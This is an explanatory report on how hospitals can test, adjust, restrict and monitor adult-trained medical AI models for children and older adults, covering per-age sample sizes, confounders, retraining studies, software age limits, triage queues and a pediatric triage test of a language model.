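They applied the formula to Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the chest X-ray software that Shin's team tested on children. Its sensitivity averaged 84% across the published results, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Sensitivity in women could therefore have been as low as 66%, though this is a mathematical limit, not an estimate. Strictly, the formula should use women's share of the patients with the disease, because healthy patients don't affect sensitivity.

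The formula gives zero when a group's share of the cases is no larger than the overall share of missed cases. If overall sensitivity is 90%, sensitivity in an age band that contributes 10% of the cases or fewer could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Infants and people over 85 will often contribute that small a share.

### How many patients each band needs

Suppose the model had found 16 of the 20 sick infants instead of eight. Its sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. The model might miss about two in five sick infants, or fewer than one in 10.

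Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest a confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points, or about plus or minus 5. Their formula for sensitivity is:

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (SE² × prevalence)

N is the number of patients needed in the band. SE is the standard error, which is the full width of the 95% confidence interval divided by 3.92. A width of 0.1 gives a standard error of about 0.0255. If the expected sensitivity is 80%, the hospital needs 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0255², or about 246 infants with the disease. If 2% of infants have it, the hospital would have to test about 12,300 infants to find that many.

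The other measures need far fewer patients. The table applies the formulas from Whittle and colleagues to the same infants, assuming a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Measure | Target precision | Infants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (80%) | ±5 points | 12,300 |
| Specificity (90%) | ±5 points | 140 |
| Positive predictive value (14%) | ±5 points | 1,630 |
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | Within about 20% | 4,900 |

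Sensitivity requires the most infants because it is calculated only from the sick ones. The number needed for the calibration slope depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. The program pmvalsampsize, available for R, Stata and Python, can calculate this number.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, gave the older, simpler advice to include at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. If sensitivity is 80%, its 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 8 percentage points with 100 such patients and 5.5 with 200. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found simulation-based calculations more reliable than such rules, and Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, also recommends tailoring the calculation to the model and setting.

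A hospital that only wants to know whether a model meets its minimum may need fewer cases. If the minimum is 80% and the true sensitivity is 90%, a test with about 110 sick infants gives the model an 80% chance of passing. A small test can show that a model fails much more easily than it can show that one passes. In the invented example, 20 sick infants were enough to show that the model failed. But if the model had detected 19 of the 20, the interval would have started at 76%, still below the minimum, so only a perfect score would have passed.

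Few published datasets are large enough to compare age bands. Walston's team calculated that a tuberculosis detector with 90% sensitivity needs 139 people with tuberculosis in each group for a confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. Of 21 datasets, 14 probably had too few cases to compare men with women. Comparing five age bands would take 695 cases even if the cases were spread evenly, and only five of the datasets had that many.

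### What to do when there are too few patients

A hospital with too few patients in an age group to test a model reliably can oversample that group, pool its data with data from other hospitals, or use a statistical model that also uses data from neighboring age bands.

Enriching the sample usually takes the least effort. The hospital collects every infant with the disease from, say, the past 10 years, along with a random sample of healthy infants from the same period. With 246 of each, it can estimate sensitivity and specificity from 492 infants instead of 12,300. But half of these infants are ill, which greatly inflates the positive predictive value. At 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 89% of the flags in the sample would be correct, compared with 14% in practice. The team must recalculate predictive values using the true prevalence and adjust the calibration results too. It should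 also include every eligible case, because picking memorable ones would make the disease look easier to detect.

Pooling data from several hospitals keeps the natural mix of sick and healthy patients. Six hospitals that each see 41 sick infants a year would together have 246. However, the pooled result is an average, so it can hide poor performance at one hospital. If the model found 90% of cases at five of the hospitals and 30% at the sixth, the pooled sensitivity would be 80%. Each hospital should therefore also check its own result, even though its confidence interval will be wide.

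Borrowing information across age groups requires no new patients. The statistical method assumes that sensitivity changes gradually with age, so it uses results from older children to help estimate sensitivity in infants. This narrows the interval, but the assumption is least reliable for the ages at which a hospital most needs an estimate. In the invented example, the clinical model found 40% of cases under age 2 and 85% at ages 2 to 11. If the method gave the older children's results the weight of 20 extra infants, the estimate for infants would rise from 40% to about 63%, even though the clinical model hadn't found any more cases in infants.

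For a rare disease in infants, the best choice is usually an enriched sample from several hospitals. Borrowing information across age bands makes more sense when the relevant anatomy hardly changes between them, such as ages 40 to 49 and 50 to 59. The team should always report the raw counts next to the adjusted estimate.

### Separating age from hospital, scanner and annotator

A model may do worse on children because of their age, or because their scans came from a different hospital or scanner or were labeled by a different person. The best way to separate these causes is to test the model on adults and children from the same hospital over the same period. Suppose the developer reports a sensitivity of 95% in adults, and a local test finds 88% in adults and 80% in children. Age differences between children and adults can't explain the 7-point drop among adults. They could explain only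 the 8-point gap between the two local groups, and part of that gap may have other causes. A children's hospital has few adults to compare, so it would need to work with a hospital that treats both.

Scanners alone can create a performance gap between age groups. The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* describes a lung nodule detector whose sensitivity was 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. False alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. If a hospital scanned its children on one make and its adults on the other, it could mistake this difference for an effect of age. The team should compare patients scanned on the same machines where possible. The effect of lower radiation doses is harder to separate from that of age, because hospitals use lower doses for children.

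Severity of illness can have a larger effect. Suppose a model finds 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones at every age. If 80% of the sick adults have severe disease but only 20% of the sick children do, its sensitivity will be 90% in adults and 75% in children. Comparing the age groups separately for mild and severe cases would remove the gap. Severity can differ by age in real data, as in Drukker's study, where the older patients tended to have more severe pneumonia than the younger ones.

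Matching patients in this way explains a gap but doesn't make the model safer. If most sick children at a hospital have mild disease, the model will still miss a quarter of them. The hospital should therefore decide whether to use the model based on the unmatched result, and look to the matched result for what to fix.

The same people should label the adults' and children's scans, with the two sets shuffled together. Ideally, one reader would specialize in children and another in adults, and both would read every scan. The team could then check whether the two readers disagree more often at some ages. Published studies often don't meet this standard. At least three of the 20 studies in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* did not make clear who had labeled the children's scans.

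Readers should also have the same information for both groups. The radiologist in Shin's study could see each child's clinical data and other scans, while the radiologists who labeled lung nodules at Texas Children's Hospital could not. A reader with more information can find disease that is barely visible on the scan. If only the readers of children's scans had this extra information, the model would appear to miss more disease in children than in adults.

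### A skin model that did better on children

Models do not always perform worse on children. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses photographs and the patient's age and sex to identify skin conditions, with 26 conditions and an "other" category as possible answers. They trained it on 12,024 adult cases from a US service that diagnoses patients remotely, then tested it on other adults from that service, patients of all ages from a similar service in Colombia, and adults at skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions.

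| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | – | 85.3% | – |
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| All patients tested | 88.5% | 79.4% | 70.9% |

The gap between the model's best and worst adult age groups was only about 1 percentage point in the United States, but about 13 points in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand. A developer who tested the model only on the US service could have reported in good faith that it worked equally well for adults of all ages.

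The model performed better on the 544 Colombian children than on any adult group in Colombia, although its training data had included no children. The overall figure of 79% includes these children, and the figure for Colombian adults alone was about 77%.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested what had changed between the United States and Colombia, using adjustments that other hospitals could copy:

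1. They compared the patients' ages and sexes directly. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40.
2. They gave some cases more weight than others so that the two groups had the same mix of ages and sexes, then compared how common each condition was. Three of the 27 categories differed significantly.
3. They adjusted for the condition as well, then compared the model's output for the images. This also differed, so the photographs themselves had probably changed. For one group of growths in women over 65, for example, the median number of photographs per case was three in the United States and five in Colombia.

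These tests can detect a change but can't show how much of the accuracy gap it caused. They can also miss real changes when the samples are small, so a negative result doesn't prove that two sites are alike.

The study doesn't explain why the model did well on children. One plausible reason is that a few common, easily recognized conditions account for many childhood skin problems, while older skin has more growths that look alike. If so, the children's cases were easier, and the model may be no better at recognizing a given condition in a child than in an adult. Comparing children and adults with the same conditions would help to settle this. The result also covers all children together, so it doesn't show how the model performs on infants. A high average accuracy could also hide poor detection of a rare but dangerous disease.

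The study shows that a hospital can't predict from the training data alone which age group a model will do worst in. A team that tested only the Colombian children, because the training data included no children, would have missed the main problem, which was in patients 65 and over. Accuracy in that group was 19 points lower than in the United States, even though the training data included people of that age. The study doesn't establish that adult-trained skin models are safe for children.

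Most of the imaging studies in children did find a drop in performance, so it is reasonable to expect one, especially when a task depends on adult proportions. A hospital should use that expectation to decide where to test most carefully, not as a substitute for testing.

The age groups with lower accuracy can differ even within one hospital. In a second experiment, Schrouff's team trained a model on patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive-care units to predict stays longer than three days, then tested it on patients in the cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units.

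### What reporting standards require

Current reporting standards call for most of the information that a hospital needs, but they leave the choice of age bands to researchers. The main standard for prediction models is Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*. It has 27 main items, and several bear directly on testing by age:

- results with confidence intervals for key subgroups, such as demographic groups (item 23a)
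- whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way across groups (8a)
- the qualifications of anyone who made subjective judgments about the outcome, and whether they were blinded (8b and 8c)
- a justification of the sample size (10)
- how performance varied between hospitals, if the researchers examined it (23b)
- a comparison of the test patients with those used to develop the model (20c).

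A paper that followed these items would let a reader check most of the steps in the test. But TRIPOD+AI covers only how researchers report a study, so a paper could comply by giving one result for patients under 65 and another for those 65 and over, even if the study included infants. The sample-size item also doesn't explicitly require enough patients in each subgroup.

Diagnostic accuracy studies have a separate guideline, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). Many tests of imaging software are studies of this kind, so a hospital that publishes its own test may need to follow STARD-AI.

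The STANDING Together recommendations of Alderman and colleagues come closer to requiring a choice of age bands. They cover both the documentation and the use of health datasets, and they encourage developers to test performance across "contextualised groups of interest", meaning groups whose health outcomes are known or suspected to differ in ways that matter for the model's intended use. Infants would qualify for a chest X-ray model because of their anatomy. Groups can also combine characteristics, such as age and sex, but each combination leaves fewer patients to test.

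## Correcting a model or restricting its use by age

A hospital whose model fails in one age group can adjust the model's output, have the model retrained, or stop using it on those patients. Retraining on children's scans recovered most of the lost accuracy in the studies that tried it, but it requires access to the model, which buyers of commercial products rarely have. They can usually change only the software's operating point or the patient ages it is used for. The table lists the options roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

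| Option | Access needed | Data needed from the age group | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the age group | Control over which patients' data reach the model | None | The model fails badly, or nobody has tested it at that age |
| Change the operating point | The model's scores and its settings | Cases with known answers | The model ranks patients well, but its scores run too low or too high |
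| Recalibrate | The model's scores | Cases with known outcomes | The ranking is good, but the predicted risks are wrong |
| Adapt with unlabeled images | The model's internal numbers | Many images without labels | Images are plentiful and expert labels are scarce |
| Fine-tune on children | The model's internal numbers | Dozens to hundreds of labeled cases | The model will be used only on children |
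| Train on a mix of ages | The same, plus adult training data | The same | One model has to serve all ages |
| Build for children only | None to the adult model | Enough labeled cases to train from scratch | The disease is rare or absent in adults |

Every option except barring also requires a separate set of labeled cases to check that the change worked.

### Changing the operating point

In *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (2024), Shin, Han and colleagues looked for better cut-offs for Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the adult chest X-ray software. They chose the cut-offs using 4,727 X-rays of patients under 19, then tested them on 2,630 later X-rays from the same hospital. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in children aged 2 and under, the best cut-off on the first set was 3, compared with the usual 15.

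| Children aged 2 and under | Cut-off of 15 | Cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, first set | 50% | 100% |
| Specificity, first set | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Sensitivity, later set | 40% | 60% |
| Specificity, later set | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Sensitivity was perfect on the first set of X-rays but only 60% on the later set. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* reports an improvement from 50% to 60%, but the 50% is the starting figure from the first set. The published percentages imply that the later set contained only five X-rays of collapsed lungs in this age group, and that the new cut-off found three of them instead of two. It also raised nearly 40 extra false alarms. For fluid around the lungs, a lower cut-off in the same age group found no additional cases in the later set and reduced specificity from 99.5% to 96.2%.

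A new cut-off can't fix a poor ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. If a sick infant scores 4 and 200 healthy infants score higher, any cut-off that catches the sick infant also flags all 200. In the later set, the AUROC for collapsed lungs in the youngest children was 0.959, which implies that at least 5% of the children without a collapsed lung scored higher than the lower-scoring of the two missed cases. Catching both cases would have caused at least about 75 false alarms.

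The AUROC within an age group therefore shows how much a new cut-off could achieve. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off with 90% sensitivity would have a specificity of about 85% when the AUROC is 0.95, 57% when it is 0.85, and 37% when it is 0.75.

### Recalibrating the predicted risks

Recalibration replaces each predicted risk with one that better matches what happened to earlier patients of the same age. The usual method works on the log-odds:

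new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The value of a raises or lowers every prediction, and b stretches or shrinks the differences between patients. In the earlier predictive-value example, where 10% of one group and 1% of the other were ill, b is 1 and a is about −2.4, the logarithm of 1/11. For EchoNext-Mini, the ECG model that exaggerated differences between patients aged 80 and over, b would be about 0.79.

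As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the ranking of patients by risk within the age group, so it has the same limits as a new cut-off. If staff see only a yes-or-no flag, recalibration and a new cut-off have the same effect. Recalibration is more useful when doctors see the predicted risk, for example when they discuss an operation with an 85-year-old.

### Adapting a model without labels from children

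Adult-trained models do worse on children's scans partly because children are smaller, and developers can reduce this problem without any labels. Liu, Gatidis and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Robust Segmentation Across All Age Groups via Continual Learning*, enlarged children's CT scans by a factor of 1.5 before running TotalSegmentator, an adult-trained program that outlines organs. The average Dice score rose from 0.53 to 0.67 at ages 0 to 3, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 at ages 13 to 16, when the children were already close to adult size. The improved score for the youngest children was still well below the adult score of 0.84.

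Researchers can also shrink adult training scans to bring the organs closer to children's sizes. In *PSAT*, Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on adult CT scans that they randomly shrank, reducing organ volume by up to 50% instead of the usual 29%. The model's Dice score for children's bladders rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on a public collection and from 0.66 to 0.84 at the researchers' own hospital, with no loss in adults. The score for the prostate also rose, but only from 0.13 to 0.24 on the public collection. A 2-year-old's prostate can be a tenth the volume of an adult's, so halving the adult organ can still leave it five times too large.

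A more ambitious method trains the model on labeled adult images and unlabeled images of children together. In the common adversarial version, a second network is trained to predict from the model's internal features whether an image shows an adult or a child, while the model is trained to produce features that don't reveal the age group. *From Adults to Children* cites a study by Yuxing Tang and colleagues in which unlabeled images raised a chest X-ray model's AUROC in children from 0.893 to 0.963, which means the chance of ranking a sick child below a healthy one fell from 10.7% to 3.7%.

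That is a large gain without any labeling, but the method has two weaknesses. If disease is much more common in one group's images than in the other's, making the groups look alike can match sick children with healthy adults. A model also can't learn from unlabeled images that a finding means something different in a child, such as that a heart taking up 55% of the chest is normal in a newborn. More training on adults alone is not a reliable substitute, since it made some of the foundation models in *From Adults to Children* worse on children.

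### Retraining on children's scans

The best evidence on retraining comes from models that outline organs. Chatterjee, Kanhere and colleagues (2024), in *Children Are Not Small Adults*, tested TotalSegmentator on CT scans from 300 adults and 359 children. The average Dice score was 0.81 in adults and 0.73 in children, with the largest gaps in small organs such as the left adrenal gland (0.68 and 0.35). They then trained one model from scratch on children and fine-tuned another that had been trained on adults. Both scored higher than TotalSegmentator on every organ, and the scoping review reports no significant difference between them. Scores for the adrenal glands rose by about half or more, but only to around 0.6.

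The youngest children have the most to gain from models trained on children's scans. *Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets* (2024), by Kartik Kumar's team in Melbourne, compared models trained on adults, on children and on both. According to the scoping review, the adult model scored only 0.07 to 0.65 at ages 0 to 2. The paper's abstract puts the bladder and spleen below 0.5 but describes the liver and kidneys as steady at every age, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 0.65. Both sources report better results when the training data included children. Every organ then scored at least 0.79 in every age band according to the review, and more than 0.85 according to the abstract.

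An older study of lungs on chest X-rays shows the same pattern by age. When Sema Candemir and colleagues adapted an adult method to the shapes of children's lungs, the Dice score rose from 0.37 to 0.86 in children under 2, from 0.83 to 0.93 at ages 2 to 11, and by less than 0.01 in teenagers.

Retraining a model on children can make it perform worse in adults, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues measured this by training the same kind of network in five ways. The last row of the table shows rehearsal, which mixes some of the adult scans back into the second stage of training.

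| Training data | Ages 0–3 | Ages 7–9 | Ages 13–16 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Children only | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Adults and children together | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Adults first, then children only | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Adults first, then children plus a quarter of the adults | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

A model trained on adults and then only on children did no better in adults than a model trained without adult data. Rehearsal, which keeps some adult data in the later training on children, prevented nearly all of this loss. It also did one or two points better in children than simple mixed training, but that difference is small enough that a hospital could reasonably choose either method.

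Retraining a model on children doesn't always make it much worse on adults. When Camilo Bermudez and colleagues tuned SLANT, the adult-trained brain MRI program, on children alone, its Dice score fell only from 0.715 to 0.698 in adults and reached 0.90 in children. Tuning it on a mix of ages gave 0.704 in adults and 0.89 in children. Because young children's heads are relatively close to adult size, the model may have needed to change less. But when Kirscher's team fine-tuned an adult model on children, its Dice score for adult prostates fell to zero. A hospital that treats all ages should therefore retest a retrained model on adults too.

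### Do the gains carry over to another hospital?

Chatterjee's, Liu's and Kirscher's teams all used Pediatric-CT-SEG, the public collection of children's scans from only three scanners. A model trained on some of these scans may do well on the rest partly because it has adapted to the scanners rather than to children. Kirscher's team checked for this using scans that were not used in training, from 50 children at their own hospital. Many of these children had cancer, and the scan settings varied. The table shows Dice scores for these 50 children.

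| Organ | Trained on adults | Trained on shrunken adults | Trained on children | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esophagus | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Left kidney | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Pancreas | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Prostate | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Spleen | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Mixed training was best for four of the five organs, but it beat training on children's scans alone by only 2 or 3 points. On the public collection, the two methods had been about equal for those four organs. Adult scans probably help because they come from many hospitals and scanners, so the model learns to handle variation that a single children's collection lacks. The team draws the same conclusion about rehearsal.

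The absolute scores matter more to a hospital than the ranking of methods. The model trained on children scored 0.83 for the pancreas on the public collection but 0.49 at the new hospital. A hospital therefore has reason to test a model locally even when the vendor reports that retraining fixed a problem in children.

Researchers at Cincinnati Children's also found that varied data helped. ITN (2024), a radiology news site, reports that models trained first on public collections and then fine-tuned on the hospital's pediatric data outperformed, including on outside data, both TotalSegmentator and models trained only on the hospital's data. However, the fine-tuned model did worse than TotalSegmentator on one child with a large liver tumor, scoring 0.59 versus 0.80.

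### How much adult data can contribute

Kumar's team argues that hospitals don't need separate models for adults and children. An earlier conference abstract by Kumar, McIntosh and colleagues, *Are paediatric-specific neural network models needed for auto-segmentation of organs*, found no significant advantage for a model trained only on children over one trained on children and adults.

Infants may be an exception. Sivaramakrishnan Rajaraman and colleagues, whose work the scoping review summarizes, trained models to outline lungs on chest X-rays. For children under 2, a model trained only on children had a Dice score of 0.93, compared with 0.64 to 0.88 for models trained with adult data. For older children, the models trained with adult data did as well or better. Developers who mix ages should therefore report results for infants separately.

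In health records, data from elsewhere mainly reduce the amount of local data a hospital needs. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, took a model trained on 2.57 million patient records from Stanford and tested it at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where the median inpatient was 7 years old. The model turns a patient's history into a numerical summary, and a simple formula uses that summary to predict eight outcomes, including death, readmission and abnormal blood tests. The researchers also continued training the model on the Toronto records, which required no labels for the eight outcomes.

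| Model used in Toronto | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conventional models built on Toronto data | 0.855 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 |
| Stanford model, after further training in Toronto | 0.901 |
| Boston model, unchanged | 0.851 |
| Boston model, after further training in Toronto | 0.886 |
| Same type of model, trained only in Toronto | 0.899 |

The last three figures are averages of Guo and colleagues' results for each outcome. The unchanged Stanford model's lead over the conventional models could be chance, but the adapted model's lead was statistically significant. Stanford has a children's hospital, so its records probably include many children. The Boston model is a better test of transfer from adults because it was trained on MIMIC-IV. It also improved substantially with further training.

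Neither borrowed model clearly outperformed the one trained from scratch on all the Toronto records, but the Stanford model needed only about 10% of those records to perform about as well. A large children's hospital could manage without adult data, but a small one might not. The conventional models were still best at predicting long stays, with an AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.839 for the adapted Stanford model.

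*Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* (Zghal, Cremona and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on adult data helps a model predict the glucose levels of 84 insulin-pump users aged 12 to 17. One version of the model trained on data from the other young patients and then on the individual patient's own data. The other trained on data from 380 adults first, then followed the same steps. The version that started with adults was more accurate, though the paper's main text doesn't give the size of the gain.

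The model's typical error half an hour ahead was 19.6 mg/dL. Zghal and colleagues consider this clinically safe for most patients, which is generous. The patients' glucose was low only about 2.5% of the time, and about 2% of the half-hour predictions put a patient in the normal range when glucose was dangerously low, so the model probably missed most of the lows. Ten minutes ahead, about 0.3% of predictions had this error, so the model would have caught most of the lows. All of the patients were at least 12, so the result may not apply to a 4-year-old.

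Adult data are of little use for some childhood diseases. Hepatoblastoma is a liver cancer that mostly affects children under 3. *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma* compared an adult-trained model with one trained on 56 children's CT scans. On 48 other scans, the adult model had a Dice score of 0.55 and the children's model had 0.86. When a disease looks similar across children and unlike anything in adults, a few dozen good pediatric cases can be more useful for training than thousands of adult ones.

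### Setting an age limit in software

A written policy that staff should ignore a model's output for infants is weak protection, because a busy clinician may see the flag before noticing the patient's age. It is safer for the software that sends scans or records to the model to check the patient's age first and withhold data from anyone outside the age limit. For scans, the software should calculate age from the date of birth and the scan date, not the processing date, because a patient scanned at 17 may turn 18 before the scan is processed.

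The check is only as good as the age data, which can go wrong in several ways:

- Emergency departments may register an unidentified patient with a placeholder birth date such as January 1, 1900. That patient passes any "18 and over" rule.
- Medical image files can store age as three digits and a letter, so 018M means 18 months and 018Y means 18 years. A rule that reads only the digits treats a toddler as an adult.
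- Staff sometimes file a newborn's first scan under the mother's record.
- A hospital may strip birth dates before sending scans to a vendor's cloud service. It has to apply the limit before that step, or send the age separately.

If the age is missing or implausible, the model shouldn't run, and the clinician should see a message explaining why. A second check can catch some wrong ages, for example by holding back any scan from the neonatal unit that lists an adult's age.

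An age limit can apply to only some of a model's outputs. Shin's earlier study found near-adult accuracy once the team excluded children aged 2 and under and ignored enlarged hearts. *Trade‐off of different deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation approaches for treatment planning* reaches a similar conclusion about LimbusAI, a commercial program trained on adults. Its average Dice score in children was only 0.71 to 0.73, and its outlines often cut off part of the kidneys and missed the lower esophagus. It could still save time on small structures in the head, which change less with age. A hospital could switch on those outlines for children and hide the rest.

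### How off-label use arises

Off-label use often begins without anyone choosing it. When a general hospital installs a tool for head CTs, its staff may set a rule that sends every head CT to the tool, including children's. The American College of Radiology (ACR), in *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022), cites a finding that children's hospitals performed just over a quarter of children's CT scans, so this could affect most of them.

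Clinicians also knowingly use adult tools on children because they lack an alternative. According to ACR's *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, only six of the 193 AI tools in ACR's catalog were cleared for children in July 2022, and none of the six was for triage, detection or diagnosis. The FDA has since cleared fracture detectors for children, but there are still few options.

Such use may be legal and may help the patient, but someone should decide on it openly. The approval should state the ages and findings it covers, the supporting evidence and the date of the next review. A hospital that changes a cut-off or retrains a product should also ask the vendor whether the clearance still applies, since the FDA reviewed the original version.

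### Triage tools and children's place in the queue

For most tools, barring children leaves them with the care they would have had without AI. Triage tools are different, because moving one patient up the queue delays others. Suppose a radiologist reads a head CT every 10 minutes, and a 4-year-old with bleeding in the brain is fifth in line, with a 40-minute wait. If a tool used only on adults flags three patients behind the child, the child's wait grows to 70 minutes, even if all three flags are correct.

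In 2022 the ACR warned radiologists that no commercial triage tool for ordering the queue was intended for children. In March 2026 Marla Sammer, who chairs its working group on AI for children, said there were still none. The ACR advises hospitals to check whether children wait longer when AI triage covers only adults, and to make sure radiologists and technologists know which patients the AI leaves out. A hospital could also give children's urgent scans a fixed high priority or have a person sort them.

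Extending the tool to children is another option, and evidence for it has begun to appear. *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of Aidoc's tool, which is cleared for adults, on 1,996 head CTs from patients aged 6 to 17. The tool had a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 94.7% and a positive predictive value of 62.5%. These figures imply that about 170 of the scans showed bleeding and that the tool missed about 10 of them.

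A hospital could use this result to justify a local trial at ages 6 to 17, but not in younger children. The result also doesn't show that children would get treatment sooner. Sammer recommends measuring time to treatment directly, along with the effect on patients the tool doesn't flag.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. A reviewer later compares the output with the final diagnoses. This tests things that archived cases can't, such as whether the age limit works on live data, how many flags each shift would get, and whether a flag would arrive before the doctor made the diagnosis.

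In the silent trial, the hospital should run the exact version it plans to use, including any new cut-off, and count results separately for each age band it chose for its earlier test. It also needs a rule for urgent disagreements between the model and the radiologist. If the model flags a bleed that the radiologist's report doesn't mention, someone should look at the scan again that day, even if the trial is then not completely silent.

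Archived cases are better than a silent trial for measuring sensitivity in children, because a silent trial takes too long to collect enough positive cases. If a hospital scans 500 children's heads a year and 8.6% show bleeding, as in the Aidoc study, it will see about 43 cases a year and need more than two years to collect 100. A silent trial of two or three months is usually long enough for the hospital to find technical faults and learn whether the model raises too many flags to manage. The hospital can then turn on the model in one age band at a time, starting with the band that has the best evidence.

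### Monitoring by age band and deciding when to stop

After launch, the hospital should track each month, for each age band, how many patients the model processed, how many it flagged, how many flags were correct, which cases it missed, and how many patients it excluded for lack of a valid age. For a triage tool, the hospital should also track the time from scan to report, including for ages at which the tool doesn't run.

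When a hospital scans few children, the monthly number of flags fluctuates, so the hospital needs limits that allow for chance. In the Aidoc study, the tool flagged about 13% of scans. At that rate, a hospital scanning 100 children a month would expect about 13 flags, and chance could explain anything from about 6 to 20. Thirty flags would call for an immediate check of recent changes to scanners or software. Sensitivity can also fall while the share of flags stays normal, so staff have to look for missed cases by comparing the tool's output with radiologists' reports or discharge diagnoses.

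The hospital should agree in advance on what will make it stop. The table suggests some rules.

| Sign | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs on a barred age | Switch it off until the age check works | IT staff |
| The whole confidence interval for sensitivity in an age band is below the agreed minimum | Bar that age band | Clinical lead |
| The model contributes to serious harm in any patient | Suspend it in that age band and investigate | Clinical lead and safety team |
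| The number of flags is outside its limits two months in a row | Hide the output and repeat the local test | Clinical lead |
| The vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes scanners | Test again in each age band before relying on the output | Vendor, IT staff and clinical lead |
| Children wait longer for reports after a triage tool starts | Change how the queue works, or stop the tool | Head of radiology |

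One named clinician should have the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a committee. If the model is used on children, that clinician should be a pediatric specialist or have one to call on. The vendor should tell the hospital about updates and known faults. The treating doctor remains responsible for decisions made with the model's help. In the United States, hospitals must tell the manufacturer about any death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused, and must also report deaths to the FDA. These reports should include the patient's age and whether the use was off-label, so that the manufacturer can check for the same fault in patients of that age elsewhere.

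## Using general-purpose medical assistants and agents for children and older adults

General-purpose language models can score well on questions about children's medicine, but in the largest test on real patients, one model relied too heavily on a child's age. These models learn from huge collections of text and can answer questions, summarize records or draft orders for patients of any age. Some also work as agents, taking several steps by themselves, such as looking up a weight, running another program and preparing a prescription. Most of the evidence about age comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and very little of it concerns older adults.

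### How assistants differ from single-task models

Unlike a bone-age program, which has one task, one kind of input and a stated age range, a general-purpose assistant has no defined patient group, so a clinician can't check a patient's age against an indications statement. Auditing the training data by age band is also impractical, because the model learned mostly from text, and text such as a textbook chapter on newborns can't be counted in patients. Researchers generally assume that the text is mainly about adults, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check this because developers don't publish all of their training data.

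Unlike a scan, a typed question may contain no clue to the patient's age beyond what the person chose to write. A parent who asks about a "baby" with a fever may mean a child of 3 weeks or 11 months, and the same fever is far more worrying at 3 weeks. An assistant can ask for the missing age and an agent can look it up in the record, which gives both an advantage over a single-task model if they do so.

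A hospital also can't apply some of the usual corrections to free text, such as recalibrating the output or lowering the decision threshold. It can usually change only the instructions it gives the model, the references the model may consult and the tools an agent may run.

### A test of ranking children by urgency

*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, could tell from two children's notes which child was more urgently ill. The notes came from 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in Northern California. Clinicians had rated each visit on the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels from immediate to non-urgent. The team randomly paired children with different ratings, so every pair had a right answer. They gave the model only the main complaint, history,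 review of symptoms and first vital signs, to imitate what staff know when a child arrives.

The model picked the child with the more urgent rating in 73% of the 114,052 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 96% of the time when one child was rated immediate and the other non-urgent, but only 61% of the time when one was rated immediate and the other emergent, the two most serious levels. Half of the pairs had one child rated urgent and the other less urgent, and the model was right in 65% of these.

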